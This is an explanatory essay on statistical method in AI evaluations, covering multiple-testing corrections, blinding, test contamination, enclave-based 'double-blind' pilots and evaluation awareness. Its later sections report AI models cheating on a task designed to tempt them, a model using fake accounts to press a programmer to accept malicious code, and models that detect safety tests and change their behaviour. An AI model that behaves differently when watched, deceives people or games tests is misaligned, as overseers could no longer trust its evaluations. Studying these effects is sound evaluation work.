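AI evaluators can often avoid much of this trade-off by running a second test. The institute could screen 20 behaviours at 0.05 without correction, then test each flagged behaviour again at 0.05 on four times as many new responses. A behaviour that hasn't changed would pass both tests with a probability of at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. A real change that the first test had a power of 0.80 to detect would almost certainly pass the second, so the overall power would stay at about 0.80 instead of falling to 0.41 with a Bonferroni correction. If nothing had changed, an average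 of one behaviour would need retesting, which would increase the total sample by 20% instead of 90%. The institute should treat a flagged danger as real until the second test is done.

### Testing for safety instead of difference

Even without a correction, a non-significant result does not show that a model is safe. Suppose the old version complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new version with 26. The p-value is 0.37, which is not significant. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen from 2% to almost 4%. With only 50 requests per version, the institute would miss almost any change of this kind, and a careless reader might take the result as evidence of safety.

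A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof: its null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The institute chooses this margin before collecting data, as the largest increase it would tolerate, say one percentage point. It then rejects the null hypothesis only if the upper bound on the increase is below one point. The bound here is 1.7 points, so the institute has not shown that the new version is acceptable. If both versions had a true compliance rate of 2%, it would need about 2,400 requests per version for a power of 0.8.

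An *equivalence test* rules out a change larger than the margin in either direction. The institute runs two one-sided tests at 0.05, one for an increase and one for a decrease, and both must succeed. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −1 and +1 points. For safety, a non-inferiority test is usually enough, because there is no need to rule out a decrease in danger.

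In a non-inferiority test, a false positive means declaring a dangerous model acceptable, so guarding against false positives now protects users. A developer that releases a model only if it passes all five tests needs no correction, for the same reason as in Rubin's claim about all five behaviours. But if the developer tests ten candidate models and releases whichever passes, it needs a correction, because each candidate is another chance for a dangerous model to pass by luck.

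When there is no older version to compare with, the institute can report an upper bound on the failure rate itself. Suppose a model never helps with a dangerous request in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. For zero failures in n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

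The bound depends on what the trials represent. If the 300 trials were five runs of each of 60 prompts, and the model always responded the same way to a given prompt, the institute would have only 60 independent trials and the bound would be about 5%. Testing with ordinary prompts also reveals little about what a determined attacker could achieve. And a rate of 1% may be far too high for a model that receives a million such requests a day.

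A family of bounds can also need correction. If the institute publishes bounds for 20 kinds of dangerous request and wants 95% confidence that all of them hold, each bound rises from about 1% to about 2%. This correction makes the institute's safety claim more cautious, whereas correcting 20 tests that look for increased danger would make an alarm less likely.

### The case against routine correction

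The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman considers routine correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary in epidemiology, according to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*. In his view, correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that attributes all findings to chance, which contradicts the basic scientific assumption that nature follows discoverable laws. Correction also makes researchers miss real effects. Many trials seem to omit it. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* found that only 85 of 300 trials corrected for multiple testing in all their primary analyses.

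Rothman is right that correction reduces power, but Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when some null hypotheses are false. Greenland and Hofman criticise Bonferroni for ignoring the consequences of errors, but they also call the advice never to correct unwise when the effects being studied are related. They think this advice is likely to mislead in very exploratory work and is wildly impractical in large searches, where nobody can intuit how many findings chance would produce.

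Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the null hypothesis itself. They argue that two groups almost never have exactly the same true average, so researchers should worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. They recommend *multilevel models*, which analyse related effects together and move each estimate towards the group average. The less precise an estimate is, the more it moves. In the simplest case, the estimate for one group becomes

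(y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where y is the group's own estimate, σ its standard error, μ the average effect across groups and τ the standard deviation of the true effects.

Suppose the institute compares sycophancy in ten subject areas, with 100 responses per version in each. The measured fall in medicine is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.4. If the average fall across areas is 4 points and the true falls vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the model reduces the estimate for medicine to 6.6 points. Bonferroni would leave the estimate at 15 points and widen its confidence interval.

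Gelman and colleagues tested the approach in 1,000 simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, in which the true effects differed only slightly. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. A multilevel model did so in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction. When Gelman and colleagues doubled the spread of the true effects, 12% of uncorrected comparisons were significant, 86% of them in the right direction, compared with 3% of multilevel comparisons, 96% of them in the right direction. A multilevel model can also find more differences than a correction would. When they compared mathematics scores across American states, where the true differences were large, it supported more confident claims than tests that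 controlled the false discovery rate.

AI evaluators have begun to adopt these models, partly for other reasons. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use them in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, because advanced evaluations have nested data and are expensive to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods which ignore this nesting give biased estimates and may lead evaluators to report nonexistent differences between AI models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The method gave more precise estimates of how the models would do on similar questions outside the benchmarks. According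 to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, it also requires more assumptions about the data. Arawjo considered a fully Bayesian approach but kept to conventional tests, although one of the recommended confidence intervals is Bayesian.

Researchers who use multilevel models still have to decide which tests belong together, because they must judge which effects are similar enough to share an average. Greenland and Hofman note that in a study of industrial chemicals, it would be absurd to pool the chemicals' effects with those of age and sex. They also note that these models do not by themselves account for the consequences of errors.

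Pooling can also hide a danger. Suppose unsafe compliance rises by 15 points on questions about weapons, again with a standard error of 5.4. The average change across subjects is zero, and the true changes again have a standard deviation of 3. The model reduces the estimated rise to 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 8.7. If the rise is real, the pooled result makes a serious problem look like noise. Evaluators should therefore report the separate estimate as well, and retest any subject where the two differ widely.

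### Tests that nobody counted

Researchers can correct only for the tests they count, and different analyses of a single hypothesis may count as separate tests. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated medical data with no real effect and analysed each data set in 48 ways. At least one analysis gave a false positive in 70% to 76% of the data sets. Correcting all 48 analyses as one family with the minP method reduced this rate to 5%. The correction works only if researchers declare every analysis they might report.

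AI developers may test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They found that some companies tested several private variants at once without having to publish every score. Meta had 27 variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

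If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best will score about two standard errors above its true value on average. To see how far chance can move a score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that noise. With confidence intervals of about 20 points either way, as in this test, the best of 27 equal variants would score roughly 20 points too high.

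The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are unreliable, because they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that some variants really are better than others, and that helping developers find them is part of a benchmark's purpose.

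New votes collected after a developer selects a variant can show whether it is better or was just lucky. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. Ideally the published score would use only the new votes. If a model had 2,000 votes when the developer selected it and the site added 2,000 more, about half of the score inflation from luck would remain. Singh and colleagues also propose making every private score public and limiting the number of variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time.

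Selection is more troubling when developers choose the variant that looks safest. Suppose 27 variants all fail 3% of the time, and the developer gives each 300 safety trials. Each variant should fail nine times on average, but the luckiest will average only 3.7 failures, a rate of 1.2%. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate would fall below the true rate about 2% of the time for a single variant, but about 42% of the time for at least one of the 27. The developer should therefore disclose how many variants it tested and retest the chosen one on new trials.

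### Error budgets for continuing programmes

An institute that tests every new release never reaches a final number of tests. It first has to distinguish repeated looks at one experiment from new experiments. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, advice for authors in dental research, lists repeated interim analyses as a source of multiple testing. If the institute checks its results five times, after every 200 responses per version, a threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% instead of the 14% mentioned earlier. Another common scheme uses very strict thresholds at first and a threshold of 0.041 at the last look, so a study that runs to the end loses little power.

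For a series of new experiments, the institute could set an *error budget*, a total false-positive probability that it divides among present and future tests. It could, for example, give the i-th test a threshold of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²). The thresholds would be 0.030 for the first test, 0.0076 for the second and 0.0003 for the tenth, and their sum would never exceed 0.05, however long the programme lasted. But with the sample that originally gave a power of 0.80, the tenth test would have a power of only about 0.2. If later models are more capable, the programme would become less able to detect problems as they became more serious.

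*Alpha-investing* reduces this decline by letting the programme regain part of its budget whenever it declares an effect. It controls a version of the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. But a long series of safe releases would still deplete the budget, so the programme would be least sensitive when the first dangerous model arrived.

A lifetime budget therefore suits published scientific claims better than safety alarms. For alarms, the institute could renew the budget with each release and accept a known number of false alarms. Five tests at 0.05 on each of 12 releases would produce three false alarms on average, and each would require a retest.

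## Blinding the people and models that score

Corrections for multiple tests limit the false positives that chance produces, but they don't help if a rater scores the new version higher because it is new. That bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a larger experiment makes the false difference more statistically significant.

Researchers can guard against it by *blinding*, that is, by hiding which condition an item belongs to. They can blind four groups, and each kind of blinding reduces a different bias:

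| Who is blind | What they don't know | Bias this reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which treatment they are getting | Changes in effort, expectations and self-reports |
| Staff who run the study | Which treatment each participant is getting | Extra help or attention for one group |
| Raters | Which condition produced the item they are scoring | Generous scores for the favoured condition |
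| Analysts | Which group is which | Exclusions and tests that suit the hoped-for result |

"Double-blind" usually means that neither the participants nor the staff know which condition each participant is assigned to, although some AI evaluators use it for tests in which the developer and evaluator keep secrets from each other. A model in an experiment may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

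Blinding differs from *random assignment*, which uses chance to decide who gets which condition so that the groups don't differ systematically at the start, and from *allocation concealment*, which hides the next assignment from whoever enrols participants. A doctor who knew that the next patient would get the new drug might wait for a healthier one. Blinding protects against bias that arises after the patient has joined the trial. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of enthusiasm for a newer treatment, which could lead to better reported outcomes even if the treatment does nothing.

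### How far unblinded scoring distorts results

Medicine has the best measurements of this bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that unblinded assessors made treatments look better than they were on subjective yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratio with unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times the ratio with blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio is the treated group's odds of an event divided by the control group's, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

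Suppose both versions of the institute's model are sycophantic in 20% of responses, or odds of 0.25. A scoring bias that multiplies the odds by 0.64 would lower the new version's measured odds to 0.16, or a rate of 13.8%. With 1,000 responses per version, the institute would wrongly report a fall of about six percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.0002.

The bias depends on how subjective the outcome is. When the review pooled four analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no effect. Whether a patient died, for example, leaves an assessor little room for opinion. In AI evaluation, whether a program passes its tests is similarly objective, but deciding whether an answer is flattering, deceptive or helpful requires judgment.

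The figure of 0.64 comes from a single analysis, and other reviews draw more cautious conclusions. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports low certainty for comparisons between separate trials, which may differ in other ways, and moderate certainty for comparisons within the same trial. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. The institute therefore has to prevent the bias, since it can't correct unblinded scores afterwards by a standard amount.

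### How to blind the scoring

Suppose that people will score 400 of the institute's responses, 200 from each version. The institute could proceed as follows:

1. **Strip names and metadata.** Someone outside the scoring team removes version names, file names, dates and any sentence in which the model identifies itself, and keeps a record of the changes.
2. **Normalise the format.** All responses get the same font, spacing and style of headings and lists. The wording stays as it is, because flattery is a matter of wording.
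3. **Mix the conditions and randomise the order.** Each response gets a random code, and each rater sees both versions in one shuffled sequence. If the old version's responses all came first, a rater who became stricter during the day would make the new version look worse. When raters compare two responses side by side, chance also decides which appears on the left.
4. **Give the key to a third person.** Somebody who neither scores nor analyses keeps the list that links codes to versions until the scores are final.
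5. **Ask for a guess.** After scoring, raters say which version they think wrote each response and what gave it away. The institute reports how often they were right.

Raters who guessed at random would be right about 200 times in 400, and nearly always between 180 and 220 times. If they were right 260 times, something distinguished the versions, but that doesn't necessarily mean the blinding failed. Raters who expect the new version to flatter less will attribute the less flattering responses to it, and if it has improved they will often be right. The reasons they give for their guesses help to distinguish a real change in behaviour from a leak. "Fewer compliments" refers to the behaviour under study, while "it always ends with a bulleted summary" suggests a leak.

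The same steps work for an AI judge, with small changes. Each response should go to the judge in a fresh request so that earlier scores can't influence later ones. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge should see each pair in both orders. The judge should guess the source of a response in a separate request, because asking about the source could affect the score.

### Experts comparing unlabelled work

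*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI models with professionals on realistic work. Experts graded 220 tasks from 44 occupations. For each comparison, an expert in the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. This took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time.

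The team removed model names from file names but did not change style or content, and acknowledges that experts may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognised AI work might have scored it lower out of distrust or higher because it was impressive for a machine, so recognition could have raised or lowered the 47.6%. It evidently did not put OpenAI first, since another company's model ranked highest.

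*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) normalised the format more thoroughly when it used an AI judge on GDPval tasks. Its software extracted the content of each document, spreadsheet or program, removed identifying details, and showed the judge the cleaned content with images of the finished work. This removes file details and much of the formatting, but an author's habits of phrasing can remain. The paper also balanced which piece the judge saw first.

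### AI and expert peer reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of academic papers with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

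GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer than Claude, judged each pair of reviews in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The reviews Claude wrote with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the other two pairs had no consistent winner (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each through a blinded web interface and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

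In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) points out that the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI model. This is stronger blinding than hiding only which review was which, though an editor in 2026 may well have suspected that AI was involved. Length and polish could also give away the AI review, and an AI judge might prefer AI prose whoever developed the model. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead, both in this test and among reviews of similar length.

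A review's content can reveal its origin even after rewriting. Claude ran an average of 12.4 web searches per review, and its training data may include work published after the manuscript was submitted. If a comment on a 2019 draft cites a 2024 paper, the citation reveals the comment's origin, but it may also make the comment more useful to the author. Removing such citations would make the comparison less fair because they are part of the review's quality.

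Blinding also doesn't make up for judges' lack of knowledge. The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays a criticism that they probably weren't experts in the papers' subjects. Such readers can judge a review's clarity and thoroughness much better than its accuracy. Two further checks partly address this problem. When GPT-5.5 received the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. An audit of the reviews written without tools counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contradicted it. It found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). The audit is more persuasive because it depends less on a general impression of quality.

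### Judges that favour their own text

An AI judge may score its own answers higher than other models' answers, a tendency called *self-preference*. Hiding the models' names may not prevent this, because the judge's own phrasing may be enough to trigger it. The effect varies in size and even direction. *UDA* (2025) had several models judge the same answers to the Arena Hard benchmark and compared how each model rated its own answers with how the other judges rated them. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did.

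These figures don't show whether self-preference is a bias. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and the gold average is also 8, there is no sign of bias, even if it gives rival models only 6. The method depends on accurate gold judgments, and these could also be biased.

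*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises another possibility, that the judge makes mistakes. A model that got a hard question wrong may be unable to see why its answer is wrong when it later acts as judge. For such questions, the paper compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference.

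*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having judges score selections instead of written text, on a task with no correct answer. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and the judge's severity. Judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

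The label effect is clearly a bias, because a false label doesn't affect quality. It is also easy to remove. The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary text, where a judge might recognise its own style, and that case is still disputed. Some of the preference measured in earlier work probably reflects better answers or errors on hard questions, but it isn't safe to assume that all of it does.

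The institute should therefore avoid a judge that resembles one version more than the other. If its judge were built from helper-4.2, a bias toward familiar phrasing could look like an improvement over helper-4.1. A judge from another developer reduces this risk, and blinded human scores on a sample of responses can reveal any remaining bias. The institute could also copy King and Worthington's check by having a third model rewrite both versions' responses in one style, but it would have to make sure the rewriting didn't add or remove flattery.

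### When participants know they have AI help

Programmers can't be blinded to whether they have an AI assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with this problem, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because developers described each task before the flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for a particular condition.

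Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the measured times were 19% longer with AI. A survey that only asked them whether AI had helped would have gotten even the direction of the effect wrong.

The time measurements weren't blinded either, since developers reported their own hours and knew which tasks allowed AI. But their enthusiasm for AI should have made the AI tasks look faster, so it can't easily explain why they looked slower. Screen recordings also let the researchers check the reported times and whether developers followed the rules. Knowing the condition could also have changed how developers worked. Some said they used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest.

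Knowledge of the conditions caused more problems in the follow-up, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part.

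Medical trials have a similar problem. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who know they are in the control group drop out more often than those who know they are getting the new treatment. Concealing the next assignment doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because the chance of getting the unwanted condition is enough to keep people away.

Suppose that a developer's tasks are all equally long, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only about 17%, even with perfect randomisation and honest timekeeping.

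METR's raw results were an 18% reduction in task time for returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger and calls its data only very weak evidence of how much AI help had improved since early 2025. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

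Researchers who can't blind participants can still blind the people who score the work. For example, someone who doesn't know which tasks allowed AI could rate the finished code. Researchers can also choose outcomes that leave little room for opinion, such as recorded time or the number of tests the code passes. They should report participants' beliefs about their performance separately from the performance itself.

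### Blinding the analysts

An analyst who knows which group is which may keep looking for errors until they like the result. Even a registered plan can't anticipate every fault in the data. Blinding lets analysts find and handle unexpected problems in the data before they can see the result.

The simplest method is to call the versions A and B. This hides the direction of a difference but not its size, and an analyst who hopes for an improvement may guess that the lower rate belongs to the new version. Shuffled labels hide more:

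1. The person with the key shuffles the version labels at random among all 2,000 responses and gives the analysts the shuffled file.
2. The analysts write their script, decide on exclusions and fix any faults, using only that file.
3. They freeze the script and deposit a time-stamped copy.
4. The key-holder supplies the true labels, and the analysts run the script once.

After shuffling, each label in the institute's first comparison would have about 180 sycophantic responses (usually between 163 and 197) instead of 200 and 160. The analysts would have to decide whether to count refusals without knowing which rule makes the difference significant.

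Shuffling can hide information the analysts should have. In that example, the new version refused 100 prompts and the old version only 20, but the shuffled file would show roughly 60 refusals under each label. The key-holder should therefore check for such imbalances and apply a rule that the institute wrote beforehand. The shuffled file must also leave out dates, file names and anything else that would let an analyst work out the true labels.

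This method also suits coding agents that search for a significant result. Any pattern an agent finds in a shuffled file is due to chance. If the agent chooses its analysis using that file, and a separate program then runs the analysis once on the true labels, the false-positive rate stays at about 5% however long the agent searched.

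## Hidden test questions and models that know they are being tested

Blinding raters and analysts doesn't help if the developer has seen the test questions and trained its model to answer them, or if the model recognises a test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Contamination and sequestered test sets

*Contamination* occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. Suppose both versions of the institute's model are really sycophantic in 20% of responses, but 200 of the 1,000 prompts used to test the new version leaked into its training data, and it learned not to flatter on those. It would still flatter on 160 of the other 800 (20%). The institute would again report a fall from 20% to 16%, with a p-value of about 0.02, but users would notice no difference.

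Leaks can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

Evaluators can protect a test by *sequestering* some of the data, or withholding it from developers. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to the consortium's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* If the two halves are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, contamination is a likely cause. NIST's AITE programme of July 2026 also tests models on sequestered data.

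Hidden test prompts are hard to keep secret once an evaluator uses them. To test a proprietary model, the evaluator normally sends each prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer could read it. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but a prompt could still end up in later training data by mistake. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but weights are valuable trade secrets and few outside evaluators receive them.

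### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid this choice. Google DeepMind supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model to two evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons provided AVERI's prompts, and the non-profit OpenMined provided the software that coordinated the test.

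The pilot relied on a *secure enclave*, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory, so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud server. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of all the software it is running. Each party compares it with the hash of the software it expects, and uploads nothing if they differ.
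3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its prompts and test code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, provided a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.
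6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its encrypted memory.

AVERI tested the model first, using AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the responses. Singapore's institute then tested the model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute had used only public material, so neither side risked revealing secrets.

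Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. They also acknowledge that the secrecy was less complete than the full procedure requires. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't conspire against them, and here Google was both the cloud operator and the model's owner. Even so, an accidental leak into training data is much less likely than under a contract alone.

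The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, which may limit how often anyone repeats the exercise. The US government is also interested in the approach. Five months before the pilot, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement on confidential testing.

### What "double-blind" means here

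The pilot was not double-blind in the medical sense, because AVERI's staff knew that every response they scored came from a Google model. A high or low opinion of Google could have affected their scores, and the enclave does not prevent that.

"Mutual secrecy", a phrase that Trask and colleagues also use, is a better name than "double-blind", because a reader who takes "double-blind" in its medical sense will assume that the raters were blinded. "Double-blind" is still defensible, since academic journals already use it for peer review in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Hiding the questions also guards against a false finding, and Isaac and colleagues compare contamination to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. But hiding the weights from AVERI protects Google's property without making the scores any more accurate.

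An evaluation could hide the prompts from the developer and also keep raters from knowing which version wrote which response. The institute could run helper-4.1 and helper-4.2 in one enclave, with software that releases their responses in shuffled order under random codes. The developer would still have to disclose how many variants it had submitted, since hidden prompts don't stop it from publishing only the luckiest score.

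### The model as a subject

The enclave hid the prompts from Google, but Gemini still had to process them to answer. A model that has never seen a particular request for help with a nerve agent may still recognise it as a typical safety-test question.

People also behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. In a randomised trial, both groups know they are in a study, so if observation makes everyone take their pills more regularly, much of its effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But two versions of a model can differ in how often they recognise a test and in how they respond to it, so the effect may not cancel out when researchers compare them. People may also get used to observation during a long study, while a model usually starts each test with no memory of the last.

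One advantage of using models as subjects is that researchers can run the same model on the same task with and without evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without an opening sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator comparing the two models would therefore find an improvement of 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 points with it. peralice calls the work very tentative,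 and the hint was deliberately blatant, so subtler signs of a test may have less effect.

The same uncertainty affects more serious cases. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press an outside programmer to accept harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

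Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning had the largest gaps between tests and real use. The result may be compatible with peralice's, because the sentence about a benchmark of agent behaviour also hinted at what the test was measuring. Evaluators therefore can't assume that models behave worse in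 real use and lower the test scores to compensate.

### Why registration and correction don't help

Suppose again that both versions flatter users 20% of the time in ordinary use. The new version recognises half of the institute's prompts as tests and flatters on only 12% of those, so its measured rate is 16%. This bias would remain even if the institute had registered every detail of its plan and followed it exactly. The same prompts would produce the same bias in every run, so another team that repeated the study with them would confirm the result.

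Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this problem, just as it does not solve the problem of biased raters. With 10,000 responses per version, the p-value would be below one in a trillion, so the result would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Blinded raters would not notice the problem either, because the responses they scored really would be less flattering.

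### How often models suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A Singapore laboratory also found awareness of being tested in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

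The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it and much weaker than acting on it. The figure is also hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary use. If the model raised the same possibility in 90% of real tasks, it would be barely more suspicious in tests, and might behave much the same in both. If the rate in real tasks were 5%, the test results would be much less informative about how the model ordinarily behaves.

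Anthropic's own measure is closer to what evaluators need. Its investigators look for signs inside the model that it is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed. A reader can't tell from the 43% whether Mythos 5.2 would behave worse outside the audit, or by how much.

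### Partial remedies

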